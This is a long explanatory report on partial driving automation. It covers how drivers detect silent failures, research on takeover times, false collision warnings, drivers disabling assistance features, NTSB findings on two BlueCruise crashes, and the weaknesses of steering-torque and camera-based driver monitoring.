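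A simple calculation illustrates his claim that a car which stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one which stops at none. Suppose a driver would run two of every 10,000 red lights without the feature. If the car stops by itself at 99 percent of them, she has to catch 98 of the remaining 100 to do as well as before. If it stops at 99.9 percent, she has to catch eight of the remaining ten.

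The same feature would be a good backup for a driver who still braked for every light herself. Koopman's argument therefore applies to drivers who let the feature brake for them, and advertising that it stops at lights encourages them to do so.

A visible cue makes a failure easier to handle. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a University of Toronto thesis, used a driving simulator to compare failures that followed an external sign of trouble with failures that had none. Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and were more aware of the situation when there was a cue.

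Hopkins also tested two displays. One issued a takeover request six seconds before a failure, and the other continuously showed the automation's current reliability. Both helped compared with no display. When there were also outside cues, drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the continuous display, perhaps because it let them connect a drop in reliability with something on the road. In a real car, though, neither display could warn of a silent failure.

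Drivers also learn about a failure sooner if they often drive where it happens. Suppose a car misses a particular half-hidden stop sign on one pass in ten. A commuter who passes it every day has a 90 percent chance of seeing a miss within 22 days. Someone who passes it once a month would need 22 months for the same chance, and might well forget the first miss before seeing a second.

Software updates can undo what a driver has learned. In the first example, the commuter's car missed 30 stop signs a year, all at one sign behind a hedge. Suppose he knows about that sign and catches 95 percent of the misses, leaving one or two a year uncorrected. An update then halves the misses to 15 a year but moves them to a sign he has stopped worrying about, where he catches only 40 percent. Until he learns the new place, uncorrected misses will occur at a rate of nine a year. The catch rates are invented,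 but they illustrate how an update that makes a car better on average can make it worse for someone who knew the old version well.

### How drivers compensate

What a driver can do about a weak point depends on how precisely she knows it.

| What the driver does | What she has to know | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over before a trouble spot | Where the feature fails | Its help at that spot |
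| Uses the feature only on some roads | Which kinds of road suit it | Its help on the others |
| Keeps a longer gap | That it may brake late | Other cars moving into the gap |
| Covers the brake with her foot | That a failure may be close | Comfort |
| Switches the feature off | Only that she doesn't want it | All its benefits |

Taking over early is the most efficient of these, because she gives up very little and doesn't have to react to anything. Using the feature only on suitable roads requires less detailed knowledge. The Utah commuters in the previous section did something similar when they used Level 2 less in demanding conditions.

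A driver who knows only that her car may respond late to the one ahead can protect herself by leaving a longer gap. At 70 mph, increasing the gap from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds adds about 103 feet and gives her roughly another second to notice that her car isn't braking, though it doesn't help if the car misses a stop sign.

Covering the brake saves the time it takes to move a foot to the pedal. If that is three-tenths of a second, a car at 70 mph travels about 31 feet less before the driver starts to brake. Few people would hold that position for an hour, so the driver also needs some idea of when to cover the brake.

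This caution makes it harder for drivers to keep learning where the system fails. A driver who always takes the wheel before a certain bend will never find out that last month's update lets the car handle it. If she brakes because the car seems late to respond, she can't tell whether it was about to brake by itself.

### Sixteen thousand takeovers

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 occasions on which driver assistance switched off on real roads. The recordings come from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Some were made around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed others. All the cars carried openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people can add to an existing car. Openpilot was controlling the car in about a third of the clips and only recording what the factory system did in the rest.

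Each clip lasts 20 seconds, with the moment of disengagement in the middle, and combines video of the road with data on speed, pedals and steering. Wang and Zhou sorted the clips by what was happening at the time:

| What the car was doing | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in its lane or following another car | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a light, sign or similar control | 3,090 | 19% |
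| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Something unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

About 60 percent of the takeovers accompanied a turn, a stop or a lane change. Wang and Zhou describe stopping at red lights and stop signs as beyond the systems' capabilities, so drivers who took over at those stops seem to have been working around a limitation they knew about. Sorting the takeovers involved judgment, and when the team relabeled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, the new labels matched the originals 79 percent of the time.

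Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following traffic. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6 percent of cases. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, since pressing the brake commonly switches the system off. In the other third, the system may have disengaged on its own, or the driver may have cancelled it with a button.

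In a smaller sample of 308 disengagements that happened while the car was closing on another vehicle, 209 began with the driver braking, and only 12 had no recorded driver input around that time.

Drivers seem to step in when the car lets a gap shrink faster than they would. Wang and Zhou measured "looming", which is the closing speed divided by the distance. If a car is 30 meters behind another and closing at 3 meters per second, the looming is 0.1 per second. They built a model of human braking from what drivers did after taking over, then used it to calculate how much looming a person would have allowed before the takeover. For every 0.01 per second of looming above that level, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20 percent.

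That fits the idea that drivers compare the car's driving with their own. But this extra measure only slightly improved predictions of when disengagements would happen, and it can't show what drivers were thinking.

Taking over did not end the danger immediately. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of those cases, the cars came closer to a collision in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before, measured by how long they would take to collide at their current speeds. A driver who waits until the car is visibly late in responding therefore has less time to avoid a collision.

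Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 97 of them, a car visible on the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared in it late or didn't match it. The recordings don't show the cause, but the driver may have been responding to something the system had not properly registered.

The collection has no figures for takeovers per mile. Because it contains only takeovers, it also can't show how often drivers failed to notice that they should act. People who install openpilot, or volunteer their recordings, probably know more about driver assistance than most owners do.

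### Does teaching help?

At Virginia Tech, Russell and colleagues separated what drivers expected from what their car could do. They modified a 2015 Infiniti so that its steering could work at two levels. At the better level, the car kept to the center of the lane and managed most curves. At the worse level, it drifted from side to side between the lane markings and needed help on curves.

Ninety-six drivers watched a training presentation that described either the better or the worse system. For half of them, the description was wrong. They then drove 36 miles on public roads in about 45 minutes, followed by 12 short trials on a test track, sometimes with a text message to answer or a video to watch. In the seventh trial, the car either left its lane or suddenly came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden behind another. A safety driver sat in the back with a second steering wheel hidden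 under a cover.

Drivers who had heard about the better system took their hands off the wheel more on the public road, whichever system they had. So 45 minutes in a car that wandered in its lane did not fully undo the effect of a few minutes of misleading training. Some of this difference in hands-off driving remained just before the surprise on the track.

However, neither the training nor the quality of the steering affected how fast drivers responded to the surprise. Perhaps hands on the wheel matter less than people suppose, or a single staged event per driver may have been too crude a test to reveal a difference. Several drivers saw the slow vehicle but chose not to brake because they wanted to "see what the car would do".

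In both Beggiato's experiments and this one, drivers benefited more from an accurate description of the system than from a flattering one. The benefit showed in where they looked and what they did with their hands. The experiments did not show that teaching drivers prevents crashes.

### Trust after a failure

A failure can make drivers more attentive without lowering the trust they report. After the surprise on the Virginia track, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before. Their trust ratings did not fall significantly, and the ratings rose over the whole session. In the Japanese simulator experiment, average trust also hardly changed during the drive that ended in a takeover.

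Drivers' trust seems to depend more on whether they expected a failure than on the failure itself. In Beggiato's simulator study, all drivers met the same problems. Trust grew steadily among those who had read about these problems in advance. It also grew, from a lower start, among those who had read about imaginary problems. Among those who had read an idealized description, trust fell from drive to drive and had not recovered by the end of the six weeks.

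A manufacturer that hides a system's weakness gains a little trust at first but loses more later, at least if drivers encounter the weakness often. If they almost never encounter it, a description that omits it could maintain their trust for years, even though drivers most need to be warned about these rare failures.

It is much less clear how soon trust returns after a single failure in a system that otherwise works well. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) stated that researchers did not yet fully understand how trust builds and changes during use. The Virginia drivers stayed more attentive for the rest of the session, but five more short trials on a test track can't show whether they would have remained so for a month.

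### Why most warnings can be false

Warnings raise a separate problem, because a driver can learn from experience that a very accurate one is nearly always wrong.

Suppose a collision warning sounds in 99 percent of dangerous moments and in only 1 percent of harmless ones, and that one moment in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million moments, 100 are dangerous, and the warning sounds in 99 of them. It also sounds in 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless moments, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a particular warning is real:

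(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

About 99 in 100 warnings are false because harmless moments vastly outnumber hazards. Reducing that proportion requires a lower false-alarm rate, since detecting every hazard instead of 99 percent of them would hardly change it.

If a moment lasts five seconds, the commuter who drives 300 hours a year has 216,000 of them, including about 22 dangerous ones. The warning catches about 21 of those in every row of this table:

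| False alarms in harmless moments | False alarms a year | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,160 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 216 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 22 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 9% |

In the top row, the car would give a false alarm about every eight minutes. No driver would tolerate that, so any collision warning that drivers leave on must have a false-alarm rate far below 1 percent.

Even true warnings are often about hazards the driver has already seen. If she has already noticed 95 percent of the hazards, only about one warning in 2,000 in the top row alerts her to something she had missed. A quick look at the road is the sensible response to each warning, since it takes very little time and braking hard every time would be dangerous.

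Some false alarms damage drivers' trust less than others. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study by Lees and Lee (2007), who distinguished alarms with no visible cause from unnecessary ones, such as a warning about a real car that posed no danger. Drivers lost trust in a system when its alarms had no visible cause, but they trusted one with many unnecessary alarms as much as one that gave only true alerts. An unnecessary alarm shows drivers what the system reacts to, which may help them form a mental model of it.

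In another simulator study in the same review, Bliss and Acton (2003) gave drivers a collision alarm that was right 50, 75 or 100 percent of the time. Drivers with the 50 percent alarm responded to it less often, but they had fewer collisions with approaching vehicles than drivers with the perfect alarm. They checked their mirrors before swerving, while drivers with the perfect alarm swerved more carelessly as time went on. The drivers in this study knew how reliable their alarm was, and drivers who have to learn this from experience may start to ignore the alarm.

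### Switching it off

Many drivers go further and turn features off. The British consumer organization Which? surveyed car owners in January 2025 and found that 54 percent turned off at least one of five main assistance features at least sometimes. Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?* gives the sample as 1,584 people, but the organization's press release says 1,561.

Drivers were most likely to turn off speed assist, which warns them when they exceed the limit and can slow the car. Forty-six percent of its users did so at least sometimes, compared with 42 percent for lane-keep assist, 34 percent for automatic emergency braking, 32 percent for drowsiness monitoring and 30 percent for blind-spot monitoring. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025), in *Driver assist technology saves lives*, report that only one in five Australian drivers with such features has switched one off, perhaps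 because Australians are more tolerant or their cars are less irritating.

False alarms only partly explain why drivers turn these features off. Most people who disabled speed assist told Which? that they didn't need it, although it does make mistakes, such as reading an unofficial 5 mph sign as 50 or a three-tonne weight limit, marked "3 t", as 30. By contrast, half of those who turned off lane-keep assist found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

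Which?'s *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’* collects complaints from drivers who answered a request for their experiences. One driver's rented Cupra was travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway when it braked toward 40 because it had picked up a speed limit on a side road. Another driver's Kia braked hard when joining a lane of traffic, and in tight bends if someone was standing on the sidewalk. People with a grievance are more likely to write in, so these accounts show what can go wrong but not how often.

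Some of the complaints stem from an unavoidable trade-off. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, told Passingham that insurers look for the safest car rather than the one with the fewest false interventions, and that the two goals often conflict. Ford faced the same trade-off with its cruise control. Better sensors can reduce both misses and false alarms, but they cost more.

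Official tests may also make a system look better than it feels to the driver. According to Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them*, these tests measure how accurately a car displays the speed limit over the distance traveled, while Thatcham checked its accuracy where the limit changes. Suppose the limit changes ten times on a 20-mile trip, and the car shows the wrong limit for half a mile after two of those changes. The display is correct for 95 percent of the distance, but the driver has seen it fail at two changes out of ten.

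Under European rules, speed assist, emergency braking, emergency lane keeping and drowsiness warnings must come back on whenever the car starts. A driver who dislikes one has to switch it off on every trip, and some do so out of habit. These drivers may never discover that a system has improved, as when MG released an update for the MG4's lane keeping after complaints.

Passingham drove 11 cars in three months, some of which braked for crossroads that didn't exist. He soon learned where each car needed extra attention, and he left the features on. An owner who switches off emergency braking after one false alarm avoids the next one but loses a backup that needs none of her attention until it brakes.

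## What happens when a failure comes without warning?

A driver who knows where her car's assistance tends to fail can take over beforehand, but when a failure surprises her, she can respond only after it has begun. Suppose her lane centering stops steering mid-bend. She has to notice that the car is drifting, understand that it won't correct itself, decide whether to steer or brake, and move her hands or feet. Then she has to steady the car without swerving into the next lane.

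At 70 mph, the car covers about 31 meters (103 feet) every second this takes. She can lose time at any point. If she is looking at a screen, she will be slow to notice the drift. Even if she is watching the road and notices it immediately, she may spend a second wondering whether the car will correct itself.

Most researchers measure takeover time only until the driver first steers or brakes, so published times leave out how long she then needs to get the car fully under control.

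### When the car asks for help

Researchers know most about takeovers that the car requests, as a Level 3 car does when it reaches its limits. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, and don't count putting hands back on the wheel. That input is usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way.

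The broadest figures come from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, who compared average takeover times from many studies. The table converts some of the times in the review into distances at 70 mph.

| Requested takeovers | Average time | Distance before the driver responds |
|---|---|---|
| Study with the fastest average | 0.69 s | 71 feet |
| Real cars from four manufacturers | 1.14 s | 117 feet |
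| Average across studies | 2.72 s | 279 feet |
| Older drivers interrupted while reading | 4.33 s | 445 feet |
| Study with the slowest average | 19.79 s | 2,030 feet |

If the driver then brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 meters per second squared, she needs about 200 more feet to stop.

The figure for real cars comes from 1,143 takeovers. Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times on the road can differ substantially from those in simulators, perhaps partly because manufacturers' test drivers expect to take over.

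Every time in the table is an average, so the table doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took. Takeover times are typically "right-skewed", meaning most drivers respond fairly quickly but a minority take much longer. The older readers' times had a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If those times followed a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, half of the older readers would respond within 4 seconds. One in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds, and one in 100 would need more than 10.3, slightly longer than the ten seconds a Level 3 car must wait under UN rules. A car at 70 mph travels over 1,000 feet in 10.3 seconds.

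Dense traffic can delay a driver's response more than a phone conversation does. In one of the reviewed experiments, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to respond on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, probably because they had to check for a safe gap before moving over. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. The type of alert also affects response time. In another experiment, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert, but 1.88 seconds when the car also vibrated.

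Drivers who get very little notice take over faster than those who get more, but they control the car less well and tend to overreact. Extra notice stops helping if the request to take over comes much too early, since drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

### When nobody asks

A silent failure comes with no request to take over, so the driver has to detect it from what the car is doing. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied this in a simulator at the University of Leeds in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Twenty students and staff supervised a car as it rounded bends at about 18 mph. In every 15-second trial, the automation began to steer slightly wrong, and the driver pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. Without intervention, the car would have left the road after 2.2 to 19.5 seconds, depending on how badly it was steering.

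Drivers did not respond after a fixed delay. If *F* is the number of seconds before the car would leave the road, their average response time was roughly

0.64 × *F* − 0.33

When drivers had 2.2 seconds to respond, they took about 1.1 seconds and had 1.1 left. When they had 7.1 seconds, they took about 4.2 and had 2.9 left. A slow response can therefore be safer than a fast one if the failure is gradual. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may add up what they see over time, so that a small error lasting several seconds prompts them to respond as much as a large, brief one does.

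In half the trials, drivers also had to listen for particular letters in a stream of spoken letters. This made them start steering later, with about a tenth of a second less time remaining, and made their first steering correction about 12 percent smaller.

Even so, drivers left the road in only nine trials, or about one in 400. Variation in the same driver's timing from one failure to the next accounted for about 61 percent of the spread in the model's predictions, and differences between drivers accounted for about 35 percent. A driver who responds well to one failure may be slow on the next, so keeping slow drivers out of these cars would solve only part of the problem.

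Mole and colleagues then used their model to predict what would happen on ordinary British roads if the automation stopped turning in a bend. A car that goes straight on while the road curves drifts sideways by

*d* = (*vt*)² / 2*r*

where *v* is its speed, *t* the time since the failure and *r* the radius of the bend. On a highway bend with a radius of 2,000 meters, a car at 70 mph drifts half a lane, about 6 feet, in 2.7 seconds. On a rural bend with a radius of 500 meters, a car at 60 mph does so in 1.6 seconds. The average requested takeover also takes 2.7 seconds, so a driver who needed that long on the highway would begin to steer just as the middle of the car crossed the line.

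The people in the experiment were faster than that. For a failure that leaves two seconds to respond, the model predicts drivers will be too late 1.3 percent of the time, or 4.4 percent if they are also listening for letters. But these drivers knew every trial would include a failure. Research on requested takeovers suggests that surprise adds about a second to response times. If drivers take that extra second, the model predicts the car would leave its lane in more than 75 percent of failures on the two example bends.

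The exact percentages may be off, because the model extrapolates from drivers' behavior at 18 mph to speeds more than three times as high. The simulator also didn't move or make engine noise, and a real driver might feel or hear a failure sooner. The large effect of one second is easier to believe, because drivers have almost no time to spare when a car takes only two or three seconds to leave its lane.

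### Drivers with something else to do

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) tested silent failures at highway speed in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks). The study also took place at Leeds, but in a simulator that moves. Thirty drivers supervised a car at 70 mph with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. The automation switched off six times in each of two 12-minute drives, and each time the steering wheel moved by a barely perceptible 0.2 degrees. A dashboard symbol changed, but no alert sounded.

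On one drive, participants read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. On the other, they also played a game on a touch screen, finding the one arrow that pointed up.

Drivers eventually responded to all 360 failures, but they took longer when playing a game. Louw and colleagues report average response times of 1.49 and 2.18 seconds. They seem to have swapped the two figures, because they give the shorter time for the drive with the game but conclude that the game slowed people down. At 70 mph, a car travels about 70 feet in the extra time.

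The middle of the car crossed into another lane after 50 of the failures, 35 of them during the drive with the game. That is about one failure in five with the game and one in 12 without it. Drivers responded after 1.52 seconds on curves and 2.41 seconds on straight stretches, yet most lane departures happened on curves. A car that stops steering may stay in its lane for a while on a straight road, but on a curve it starts to leave its lane immediately.

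Drivers also improved with practice. They took 2.21 seconds on average to respond to the first failure of each kind on a drive and 1.57 seconds to the third. On a real road, months might pass between failures, so the driver's response time would be closer to 2.21 seconds each time, or even longer.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

The game can't explain the 15 lane departures that happened without it, when drivers were mostly looking at the road. Louw and colleagues compare them with the results of a test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), in which Victor and colleagues had people supervise a car that failed to avoid a stationary car or a garbage bag in its path. More than a quarter of the drivers hit the obstacle with their eyes on it, even though they had received explicit, detailed instructions about the system beforehand.

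These drivers had noticed the obstacle, unless they were staring without taking anything in. Many probably expected the car to deal with it, so they did not decide to act until it was too late. Several of the Virginia drivers in the previous section held back for a similar reason.

A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake uses up her own time to stop, as at the stop sign in the second section. At 70 mph, a car that brakes gently has to start about 535 feet from a stationary vehicle. If it doesn't, 3.3 seconds later even her hardest braking will be too late. Moving her foot and pressing the pedal might take one of those seconds, which leaves her a little over two to decide that the car won't brake.

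A driver must therefore watch the road and be ready to act before she is sure that the car has failed. Her experience makes this harder, because if the car has always braked in time, waiting has always been the right choice.

### Steering together or taking turns

A driver who is already steering might have less to decide. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and car. Twenty-four people in the Netherlands wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a two-lane country road at a fixed 31 mph, repeatedly overtaking slower traffic. They could steer but not brake. At some point in each of eight automated trials, the car steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, as if it hadn't detected him.

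In half of these trials, the driver and the automation steered together, and the wheel transmitted each one's force to the other. In the other half, they took turns. The automation steered until the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, then gave up control, and gradually resumed steering about a second after she stopped pushing.

Drivers reacted much sooner, by about 1.3 standard deviations, when they shared the steering with the car. They also used less force and stayed further from a collision with the motorcyclist. A driver who is already steering can feel the car begin to go wrong and correct it without first deciding to take over.

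George and colleagues timed the two kinds of reaction differently, which may explain some of the difference between them. When the steering was shared, they counted a reaction from the moment the driver's force opposed the automation's, but when it was traded, they counted one only once the driver took control. They had also warned the drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and all the drivers were between 23 and 36 years old. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

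The drivers' impressions were a poor guide to their readiness. Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report more control over the car, contrary to what the researchers expected.

### Two BlueCruise crashes

Hands-free systems take the opposite approach to shared steering. In early 2024, two drivers using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary cars at over 70 mph within eight days of each other. Both crashes happened at night, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

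The 44-year-old driver in the San Antonio crash was on a straight, dry, lit stretch of highway with a 70 mph limit, following directions to a charging station. According to the NTSB, the car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again at 8 seconds. In the last five seconds, while the Ford covered about 550 feet, he looked ahead three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. Each look at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds.

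He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may well have believed this, which is a good reason to trust gaze recordings over drivers' memories.

The car's automatic emergency braking was on but did not detect a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect such systems to identify a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed at night. As the first section explained, the cruise control is designed not to respond to stationary cars when it is operating above 65 mph. Nothing had broken, so the car had no fault to report, and the driver was the only remaining safeguard.

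In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. It also cited the Honda's position in the middle lane, where its driver may have stopped because he was drunk. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit.

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in a highway work zone. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman in a Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, 27 mph over the limit, and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

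The NTSB blamed the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and her distraction, probably by a cell phone. It again cited overreliance on the automation, and this time misuse of it as well. It listed her speeding as a contributing factor, along with Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run that fast in a work zone. A car braking hard needs about 215 feet to stop from 72 mph but 83 feet from 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that at the lower speed, the Ford's collision systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

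In each case, another driver had reached the same obstacle moments earlier and avoided it. The driver of the Chevrolet in San Antonio changed lanes quickly and carried on. In Philadelphia, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers at the side of the road. She was unhurt. Judged only by takeover time, her response would have been a success, because she noticed the danger, decided and acted in time, even though she could not then steady the car.

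Two crashes can't show how often a known limit of the car coincides with an inattentive driver, because they weren't a random sample and the NTSB did not compare them with uneventful trips. They also can't show that BlueCruise made the drivers inattentive, since people drive drunk, speed and look at screens in ordinary cars too. The navigation display might have distracted the San Antonio driver on any trip, although someone who had to steer would probably have spent more time looking at the road. Automation complacency plausibly contributed to both crashes, but it is hard to say how much, especially in Philadelphia, where the driver was impaired.

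We also can't tell from official counts how common such crashes are. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. A manufacturer can't report a crash it doesn't know about, and the NTSB concluded that the federal data on these crashes are probably incomplete.

### Fog, dust and glare

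The Fords were not designed to detect the situation in which they failed, but Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is meant to detect poor visibility. The NHTSA investigation mentioned in the first section concerns whether it does.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in fog, dust or sun glare. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an "engineering analysis". According to Land Line, the upgrade means NHTSA has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem, though it may still close the case without finding a defect. In several of the crashes, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes under review, and acknowledged that it may have underreported crashes because of gaps in its data.

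The investigation was still at this stage in mid-July 2026 and could lead to a recall, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026).

A late alert is particularly bad in poor visibility, because the driver can't see well either. Suppose fog limits her view to 300 feet. At 70 mph, a stationary car comes into view less than three seconds before she would reach it. Hard braking on a dry road takes 200 feet, so she has about one second to see the car, understand that the automation will not stop, and press the pedal. On a wet road, she might have no time. The only good response is to slow down before anything appears, so the system has to alert her as soon as she enters the fog. A driver who waits for that alert is relying on the system to detect when poor visibility impairs it, and NHTSA is questioning whether it can.

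Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not show how often the software misses poor visibility, because no one files a crash report when a car drives through fog without an alert and hits nothing.

### The driver's foot on the accelerator

People can also blame the automation too soon. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had been using the car's self-driving software. In July, the NTSB reported that he had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* gives the speed as more than 113 km/h (70 mph) in a 48 km/h (30 mph) zone.

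The finding is preliminary, and it doesn't explain why he pressed the pedal. But it makes a silent software failure a much less likely cause than his first account suggested.

The New Jersey stop-sign crash in the first section also needs careful interpretation. Tesla reported the system as "Verified Engaged", but the system in Katy was also engaged shortly before the driver took over the speed by pressing the accelerator. "Engaged" alone doesn't establish whether the New Jersey car ran the stop sign by itself or its driver was pressing the accelerator.

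A crash record can also hide the role of driver assistance. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, so if a driver brakes a fraction of a second before a crash, the record may show that the system was off at impact, even if it drove her into danger.

To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know what the driver and the system each did, second by second. No federal rule requires cars with partial automation to record this. In San Antonio, the Ford had a module that should have saved camera images and any collision warnings from the last seconds before the crash, but it recorded nothing.

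## Can a car be designed to keep its driver watching?

A Level 2 car depends on its driver to catch the failures it doesn't detect, so manufacturers fit a *driver monitoring system*, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether she is attentive from her gaze, her head position or her hands on the wheel. These are only signs of attention, and a driver can learn to show them while doing something else.

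### From torque sensors to cameras

The older method measures torque, the small turning force that a hand puts on the steering wheel. In the hands-on mode of the 2022 Ford, a message appears after 15 seconds without torque. But torque is a poor measure of attention. A driver who rests her hands lightly on the wheel may get a warning while she is watching the road, and a driver who isn't watching can fool the system. Some in China did so by hanging a weight of a few hundred grams on one side of the wheel, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds.

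Cameras give more direct evidence. The Ford's camera sits on top of the steering column and follows the driver's eyes and head. The software divides her surroundings into zones, such as the windshield, the center screen and the footwells, and treats only the windshield as attentive. If she looks elsewhere for five seconds, the car starts a sequence of alerts:

1. It shows a message and sounds a chime. (If she is looking at the instrument panel, the message comes first and the chime three seconds later.)
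2. It makes a continuous sound and adds an alert she can feel.
3. It brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't see the lane lines.

At 70 mph, the car covers about 510 feet before the first alert.

The IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) recommends a similar sequence, with pulses of the brakes before the final stop. It also recommends locking the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip once the car has had to stop itself or has issued too many reminders. This gives a driver who values the feature a reason to respond early.

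### A glance of a fifth of a second

The Ford's five-second timer reset whenever the camera detected the driver looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole trip without an alert. She would watch the road 4 percent of the time and travel about 490 feet between glances.

The driver in the San Antonio crash did something similar. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, and each look reset the timer. The three looks lasted one second in total, according to the NTSB's more detailed account (it gives 0.4 seconds elsewhere). The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

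Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, has stricter criteria. To earn its top rating, a car must alert a driver who looks away for more than three seconds. It must also detect repeated short glances that add up to ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the timer. If that look clears the whole total, a driver could still spend nearly ten seconds on short glances away, look up for two, and start again without being detected.

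The NTSB found another weakness when it had a test driver in a similar Ford hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it couldn't see the phone between the wheel and the windshield. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The driver in the Philadelphia crash had been holding a rectangular object in that position two seconds before impact.

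Ford's monitoring system also isn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from how the driver steers, so it can't help while the car is steering.

Better cameras could fix some of these faults, and the NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone. But no camera can detect whether a driver looking at a stopped car has decided to brake. In the test-track study in the previous section, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

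### Fourteen drivers and 3,858 warnings

Drivers also learn how the monitoring works. The IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car's Autopilot relied entirely on a torque sensor to monitor the driver. When the sensor detected no hands on the wheel, the car showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly.

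The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough. They usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended with the car locking the driver out of Autopilot, 12 of them for the same person.

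Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while escalations fell by 64 percent, so the chance of a reminder escalating fell by about 71 percent. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would conclude that its drivers had become much more attentive.

The cameras in the car showed instead that, as the weeks passed, drivers looked away, did other things and had both hands off the wheel more often during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. They also took their hands off again sooner once an alert had stopped. They had learned that they could stop an alert by nudging the wheel, which they could do without looking at the road.

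This looks more like compliance than attention. Still, a driver who responds every few minutes is at least awake, and the reminders may have cut short some long lapses. Suppose a driver used to look away for ten seconds every two minutes and now looks away for three seconds out of every ten. Her longest lapse has shrunk by 70 percent, but she now spends 30 percent of her time looking away, up from 8 percent. The IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure.

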